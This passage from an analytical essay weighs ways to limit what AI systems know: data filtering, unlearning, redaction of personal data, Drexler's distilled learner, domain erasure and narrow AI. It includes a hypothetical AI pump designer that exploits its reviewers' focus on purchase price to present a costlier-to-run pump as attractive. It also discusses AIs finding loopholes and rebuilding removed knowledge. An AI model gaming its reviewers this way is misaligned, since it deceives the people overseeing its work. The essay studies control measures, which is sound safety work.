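Any filter depends on labels, and labels for economics would contain many mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) presents a method that tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. The developer reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as being on that subject changes only this part, while text labelled as harmless trains the rest of the model with this part switched off. Uncertain text trains the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

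This helps because text about the unwanted subject mostly changes the part of the model reserved for it, even when the text is unlabelled. The researchers tested the method by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. For the same loss of biology, the model kept more of its other knowledge than models trained on filtered data did. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, seven times as many as after RMU, a standard unlearning method, but no more than after a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method also slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6 per cent.

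Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models to be bad at the removed subject. They filtered out the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20 per cent of the training text. Once every 50 training steps, they used some of these documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured the effect by how many tokens of medical papers a model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

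| Method, on models with about 1 billion parameters | Tokens needed to relearn | Compared with filtering | Damage to medical answers | Damage to biology answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1× | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2× | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4× | 4.09 | 0.59 |

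The last two columns show how much less probability the model assigned to the correct answers than an unfiltered model did, on a logarithmic scale where higher numbers mean worse performance. DETER damaged knowledge of biology much less than RMU did, while the two damaged knowledge of medicine by nearly the same amount. In the smallest models, with 113 million parameters, DETER's advantage over document filtering was only threefold, so the advantage seems to grow with model size.

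The absolute figure of about 2 million tokens is less impressive, since it is roughly the length of twenty novels and 0.01 per cent of the model's training data. It can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, which used larger models and tested them on exam questions instead of measuring how well they predicted text. By the end of a longer round of retraining, DETER was no better than token filtering on the medical questions.

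### Tests on economics and law

All the main experiments on filtering concern biology or medicine. No published experiment appears to have filtered economics or law out of a model's training data and then tested what the model could do.

The closest work is on unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues report that Li and colleagues tried in 2024 to make models unlearn economics and law, along with physics, chemistry and computer hacking. Even a good result would only weakly support restricting economics, because retraining usually reverses unlearning quickly. O'Brien and colleagues used the documents on economics and law as examples of harmless text when they trained their classifier.

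### Finding names and personal data

Developers remove names and other personal details from training data mainly to protect privacy. The simplest method uses pattern rules to find details with a recognisable format, such as the @ sign in an email address or the number of digits in a phone number. Names have no such format, so developers find them with named-entity recognition, in which a model labels words as people, organisations or places, partly from context.

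*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compared these methods on a sample task that turned résumés into profiles. Pattern rules alone found 88.9 per cent of the personal data but missed every name that was not on a list. The three systems with named-entity recognition found all the personal data and left all the business terms in place.

Names are probably easy to find in résumés because they appear where a reader expects them. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports more mixed results. Microsoft's Presidio, one of the tools in the résumé test, found every email address and nearly every phone number, but it missed 38 to 48 per cent of locations, and a similar share of the locations it marked were wrong.

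Detecting every name is not enough, because only some of them should be removed. A court report, for example, might need to hide a witness's name but keep the judge's. In *ReCoPII* (2026), systems that masked everything they detected hid at least 95 per cent of the items they should have kept and left about 13 to 14 per cent of the sensitive items visible.

Language models can remove personal data better than fixed rules. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes a model that rewrites text without the personal data. With a single general instruction, the model had higher recall and precision than a collection of specialised detectors on over 20,000 sentences covering 108 types of personal data. The sentences were artificial, with invented details inserted.

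*Surprise Masking* (2026) proposes hiding tokens that a language model cannot easily predict from the preceding text, such as those in a random key or phone number. The method therefore suits arbitrary facts, and would tend to leave in anything a good reader could have guessed. In one test on computer code, raising the share of private tokens caught from 59 to 98 per cent meant hiding 84 per cent more tokens.

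These tools look for personal data, which covers only some of the facts that matter in a plan to gain money. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) limited its training data to the 24 most common of 225 entity types. A firm's choice of software supplier, which mattered in the Bybit theft, isn't personal data.

### Deleting, masking and replacing

Once a tool finds a name, the developer has to decide what to do with it. An invented example is the sentence "Priya Nair approves large payments at Halden Foods."

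| Treatment | What the model reads | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | "approves large payments at." | Very little, and the grammar is broken |
| Masking | "[Person] approves large payments at [company]." | One person can approve large payments at a firm |
| Replacing | "Joan Cole approves large payments at Brent Mills." | The same, plus a false fact about two invented names |
| Leaving the name but not training on it | The original sentence | The same as with masking, and possibly something about the names from context |

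Replacing names with substitutes produces the most natural text. If the developer always uses the same substitute for a name, a model can also connect what different documents reveal about that person, and might then identify them. Masking every person with the same label breaks that connection.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a large developer removes personal data in practice. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection used automated filters to detect personal data that training did not need, then removed or redacted it. It also scrubbed sensitive personal data from the whole corpus and removed duplicates to reduce memorisation. The section on these filters gives no error rates, which matter at this scale because a filter that missed 1 per cent of a billion names would leave ten million in the data.

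There is little direct evidence on how removing names affects a model's abilities. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* warns that wrongly removed text affects how useful a model is, and *Redacting Personal Data* leaves the effect of placeholders on a model's answers to future work. The nearest measurement is probably Rathi and Radford's experiment, in which replacing medical words with a marker did no noticeable harm outside medicine and biology. Names are spread more evenly across subjects than medical words, so removing them could have a different effect.

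### A news paragraph without its names

Suppose the training data contain this invented news item.

> Halden Foods, a frozen-meal maker in Leeds, has borrowed £40 million from Northgate Bank against its warehouse in Wakefield, its finance director, Priya Nair, said on Tuesday. The interest rate is 3.5 percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate. Halden may not pay dividends while its debt exceeds four times its annual earnings, and the ratio was 3.8 in March. Its biggest customer, Farrow Supermarkets, buys a fifth of its meals under a contract that ends in June.

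A filter that masks named entities produces this.

> [Company A], a frozen-meal maker in [place], has borrowed £40 million from [company B] against its warehouse in [place], its finance director, [person], said on Tuesday. The interest rate is 3.5 percentage points above [institution]'s base rate. [Company A] may not pay dividends while its debt exceeds four times its annual earnings, and in March its debt was 3.8 times earnings. Its biggest customer, [company C], buys a fifth of its meals under a contract that ends in June.

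Seven names have gone, but most of the content is still there.

- **General theory.** Lenders ask for security, charge companies more than the base rate, and may stop a borrower from paying out cash while its debts are high.
- **Particulars without a name.** The amount, the interest margin, the debt limit, the March figure and the month when the contract ends are all still in the text. Some tools would also mask the dates and amounts.
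- **Derivable facts.** If the debt stays the same, a fall in earnings of just over 5 per cent takes the ratio from 3.8 to more than 4. Losing a customer that buys a fifth of the meals would very probably do that, so the dividend depends on the June contract.
- **Possible identities.** The pound sign points to Britain, so someone could search the companies register for a frozen-meal maker that had recently pledged a warehouse.

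A model that read thousands of such paragraphs would learn how company loans work without learning who had borrowed from whom. Such a model would be close to the opposite of a domain-restricted AI. Removing names would be a poor safeguard, since an agent can look them up later, and SocioHack's fictional settings suggest that a model doesn't need real names to find a loophole.

A token filter for finance would instead hide words such as "borrowed", "dividends", "debt" and "earnings" and keep the names. The model could learn that Halden Foods is connected to Northgate Bank and a warehouse in Wakefield, but not why the end of the Farrow contract might matter to shareholders.

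If an agent built on that model later read the original paragraph, it would come across words it had hardly seen in training. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that it could answer a question if the paragraph stated the answer. It would have more trouble working out the risk to the dividend. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could repeat medical words from a question but almost always misused them, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Those models were small, and a much larger one might work out what a dividend is from the paragraph.

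## Proposals to limit what an AI knows, and the level each one targets

A filter only implements a decision about what an AI system should not know. Most proposals to limit that knowledge would remove whole subjects rather than names or account numbers. One test of such a proposal is whether the restricted system could still do ordinary work, such as designing a cheaper water pump.

### What a pump designer needs to know

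Suppose a farm wants to raise 2 litres of water a second by 30 metres. The pump draws 2 × 9.81 × 30 watts, or 589 watts, divided by its efficiency. At 50 per cent efficiency it draws 1,177 watts, and at 65 per cent it draws 906. Over 2,000 hours a year the better pump saves 543 kilowatt-hours. If it costs $150 more to make, the savings cover the difference in about 17 months when electricity costs 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, and in five and a half years at 5 cents. Working out which pump is cheaper therefore requires prices as well as physics.

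| What the designer might receive | Level | What else a system could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The idea that a dearer part can pay for itself | General theory | Judge any other investment |
| A safety standard for pumps | Published rule | Find a design that just escapes the standard |
| The prices of bronze and electricity | Operational facts, findable | Very little |
| A supplier's quote, spare capacity and debts | Operational facts, mostly private | Press a desperate supplier for a discount |
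| The login for the purchasing account | Operational fact, arbitrary | Spend the farm's money |

The system needs only the knowledge in the first three rows to do the design. The last two rows become useful when it also buys the parts, and knowing them gives it far more leverage.

### Drexler's small learner

The engineer Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed separating a system's ability to learn from what it has learned. His plan was for a time when AI systems could rapidly improve other AI systems, but nobody could inspect their contents or fully control them. It has three main steps.

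1. **Distillation.** An AI system rewrites another to make it as small as possible, on condition that it can still learn new subjects well. ("MDL" stands for minimum description length.) Facts take up space, so the rewriting tends to discard them.
2. **Metering.** People teach copies of this small learner only the subjects that each copy needs.
3. **Restarting.** After each job, a copy returns to a saved state and loses whatever the job revealed.

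Drexler expects the small learner to keep mathematics, logic, statistics and other formal subjects, because learning depends on them. He expects it to lose everything that depends on history, including vocabulary, since a system can't work out from logic alone which language its users speak. The same argument applies to statutes and account numbers, but it applies less well to general theory, because game theory and option pricing are largely mathematics. A distilled learner might work out how rational bargainers behave even if it knew nothing about banks.

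Drexler's own example is an engineering system with separate components. One talks to users, another turns their wishes into a physical specification, and others generate designs and test them in simulation. For the pump, the specification could subtract 2 points for each watt the pump uses and 150 points for the better design. Saving about 270 watts is worth about 540 points, so the design component would choose the efficient pump. It wouldn't need to know that a point is a dollar, or that 2 points represent five years of electricity. But setting the points requires that knowledge, so it has moved to another part of the system or to a person.

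Ignorance of economics would not prevent every loophole either. Suppose a standard requires a $60 safety switch on any pump that draws more than 800 watts. Two small pumps drawing 453 watts each would do the same work without the switch, and the design component would choose them if the second pump added less than 60 points. It could find this loophole from the constraint alone, but it could not search for other rules to exploit.

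Restarting an AI system for each job, with no memory of earlier ones, helps prevent mosaics, in which separate facts reveal something sensitive when combined. A system that remembered 500 jobs could compare suppliers' quotes and work out which suppliers badly needed orders. If it restarted each time, it would see only the quotes for the current job.

Drexler doesn't think these measures are enough by themselves. He warns that people could combine safe specialists into a dangerous system, and that inferences from everyday knowledge may be "extraordinarily hard to judge". The plan also requires a learner that starts with no knowledge, but current language models acquire their general skills and their knowledge of money from the same text. No developer appears to have separated the two at a useful scale.

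### Erasing what lies outside the domain

A workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed a way to keep a system's reasoning within a domain. Training uses a separate network to try to read forbidden information from the system's internal state, and changes the system until that network fails. To preserve useful abilities, the method erases only knowledge that goes beyond a simple model already considered safe.

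This method could target any level, depending on what the second network looks for. Its weakness is that somebody has to define what lies outside the domain. A list of forbidden subjects will miss some, and the system may find a solution that uses one of those. A list of permitted subjects would be safer, but nobody has a reliable way to erase everything else.

Allowing simple knowledge works for the pump, because its designer could know that bronze costs more than iron without being able to predict how a supplier would respond to a threat. It works less well in finance, where harmful plans can depend on simple ideas. The loan against overvalued shares uses an idea students learn early, so a baseline that includes ordinary commercial sense might already include most of the theory behind the plan.

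### Systems without models of people

Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* targets general theory about people rather than markets. Removing individuals' names would do little to achieve the paper's aim, because a system can learn what reviewers tend to approve of without knowing who those reviewers are.

They compare the problem to an exam, where a student who studies past papers instead of the subject may earn a mark that doesn't reflect knowledge of it. An AI pump designer that understood its reviewers might notice that they look mainly at the purchase price. It could then offer them an inefficient pump that costs $150 less to buy but about $109 a year more to run. A designer without that understanding might choose the same pump by mistake, but it would have no reason to make the choice look attractive.

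Their second argument is that knowledge of people can make bugs more dangerous. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a goal, a system that knows only about pumps produces a terrible pump, but a system with a detailed model of what people want could produce something much worse, because that model also covers what they most want to avoid.

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that developers should model people very well or not at all, and should choose early, though they don't claim that their arguments are decisive. A system trained in a computer-generated world would be less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. This seems feasible for a pump simulator, but it is much harder for a system that negotiates with suppliers, since negotiation is largely a matter of predicting people.

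### Narrow and bounded systems

More recent proposals define an AI's job and restrict whatever falls outside it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants superintelligent systems that mostly specialise in particular domains. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he worries about self-improving systems that "know every aspect of our science and society". He also wants AI to improve water systems and supply chains, and a supply-chain AI needs to know at least prices and delivery times. But he doesn't explain which knowledge of society such AIs should lack.

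Suleyman's main example is a medical system that diagnosed 85 per cent of a journal's difficult cases, compared with about 20 per cent for doctors. He calls the system an orchestrator, a program that directs other models. Its narrow purpose doesn't remove knowledge of other subjects from the models it directs.

Supporters of "bounded AI" want a system that is strong enough in one domain to be valuable, too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe, and easy to interrupt. They target a set of abilities rather than a level of knowledge, so a developer could meet their goals by removing theory, withholding facts or limiting what the system can do.

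Bengio and colleagues describe the systems that are hardest to control as combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, so a limit on any one of these might be enough. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in its domain but lacks autonomy and generality. An AI pump designer that only returned drawings would be similar. To email suppliers and place orders, it would need more autonomy and probably more generality.

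*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, recommends a narrow tool wherever one is viable. A bounded task with defined data and measurable results is easier to check. The paper acknowledges that in many cases no narrow tool will be viable, because the data are missing or development costs too much.

Narrow training can also fail for a technical reason, because a narrow skill can depend on broader training. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small neural networks to say whether the number of ones among 16 particular binary digits was odd or even. None of 40 networks trained on that puzzle alone solved it within two billion examples. When the researchers mixed in four easier puzzles, each covering four of the digits, 27 of 40 succeeded. They call the puzzle contrived and note that self-driving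 cars do well without training on a wide range of text.

The alternative is to train a general model and cut it down. Michaud and colleagues did this with a small language model, keeping only what it needed to predict computer code. After some retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to code. The model apparently had no separate section for code that they could keep. They didn't test how much the smaller models still knew about other subjects, so a model cut down to design pumps might still know a good deal of economics.

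### Theory as the target

The best argument for restricting theory is that theory is compact and works on every target. The idea that a borrower can surrender collateral instead of repaying can be stated in one sentence, and it applies even to lenders that don't exist yet. A developer who could remove that idea would not need to keep a list of vulnerable lenders.

But the same compactness makes theory easy to relearn from ordinary text such as novels and newspapers. An AI system can also learn theory from published rules, since a mortgage statute has to specify what happens when the borrower stops paying.

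Theory is also necessary for much useful work, including protection against the plans that worry developers. A purchasing system with no knowledge of fraud can't recognise a false invoice. The restriction therefore impairs some tasks much more than others. The pump's design component could work from points, but its purchasing component would be nearly useless.

### Operational facts as the target

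Operational facts are easier to define than general theory. A firm knows which payment logins it holds, and can keep them from an AI that designs pumps without affecting the designs. Luuk recommends dividing critical knowledge into compartments at its source and limiting what each AI system can retrieve. Institutions already restrict their own staff's access this way, so they could do the same with AI systems without a breakthrough in machine learning.

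Specific operational facts are hard to restrict because there are so many of them and they change quickly. Suppose a developer lists 10,000 sensitive facts about suppliers, and 1 per cent of them change each day. After a month, about 26 per cent of the list is out of date, and the new facts aren't on it. Many of the facts are also public, and a system that can't get information about one weak supplier can look for another.

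The rapid change also helps the developer. If a system learned all 10,000 facts in training, only about 3 per cent of them would still be correct a year later. Removing such facts from training data therefore matters much less than controlling what the system can look up. Lasting facts, such as a flaw in software that nobody updates, are an exception.

### Published rules as the target

Hiding published rules from everyone would defeat their purpose. People can't obey a secret statute, and users can't easily check a smart contract whose code is hidden. That leaves two ways to reduce the danger.

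One option is to repair the rules. The pump standard could apply to an installation's total power instead of to each pump, which would close the two-pump loophole to every designer, human or machine. Mango Markets could have lent less against thinly traded tokens. Repairing rules doesn't require any AI developer to cooperate. But it can be slow, as Australia's unchanged citizenship rule shows, and a new rule may leave the underlying weakness in place.

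The other approach is to limit one system's access to the rules. The pump designer could receive the pump standard and no other law. This works only if the training data didn't already contain the other laws, and it doesn't affect other people's systems. It can also cause accidental lawbreaking. Anthropic's shopkeeping agents nearly signed an illegal onion contract because they failed to recall the ban, and a system that had never read about the ban would have done no better.

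### Rebuilding what was removed

One objection to all these proposals is that a capable system will rebuild the knowledge its developers removed. Models can already infer some withheld facts from scattered evidence, although they cannot infer random secrets. A pump-designing system that saw the points for bronze rise after every large order might work out something like supply and demand. Drexler's restarts would make this harder, but a system that handles purchasing needs some record of past orders.

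Supporters can reply that a restriction doesn't have to last forever. Luuk argues only that knowledge limits can be "made costly to circumvent", and Drexler wants to gain time for research, gain experience with powerful systems, and perhaps use safe specialists to help solve the control problem. Suppose a system needs 10,000 observations to learn how its suppliers behave. At ten queries a second, it finishes in 17 minutes. If its operators allow only 100 queries a day, it needs 100 days, and they have that long to notice. The missing knowledge causes a long delay only if access is also limited.

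Delay helps less if competitors build unrestricted systems in the meantime. A 100-day delay, for example, achieves little if a rival's system can do the same harm tomorrow. Luuk cites Bostrom's warning that severely limiting one system leaves another to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

Supporters of restricting theory would have to show that a model trained without economics stays bad at making money even when it can read market documents, and is still good enough at other work for people to use. Their opponents would have to show that such a model can and does rebuild the theory under realistic limits on memory and access. Cheap textbooks don't prove this if the model can't get one. Supporters of restricting facts would have to show that a system with all the theory fails without private facts, even after trying public substitutes. Their opponents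 would have to show that those substitutes are plentiful and easy to get.

One experiment could test both disputes. Researchers would train two similar models, one with economics and one without, and have each run the same simulated business twice, once with private facts about suppliers and once without. They would measure how much money each model gained improperly and the quality of its pumps. If the model without economics gained little even with the private facts, that would favour restricting theory. If it gained as much as the other model with the facts, and both gained little without them, that would favour restricting facts.
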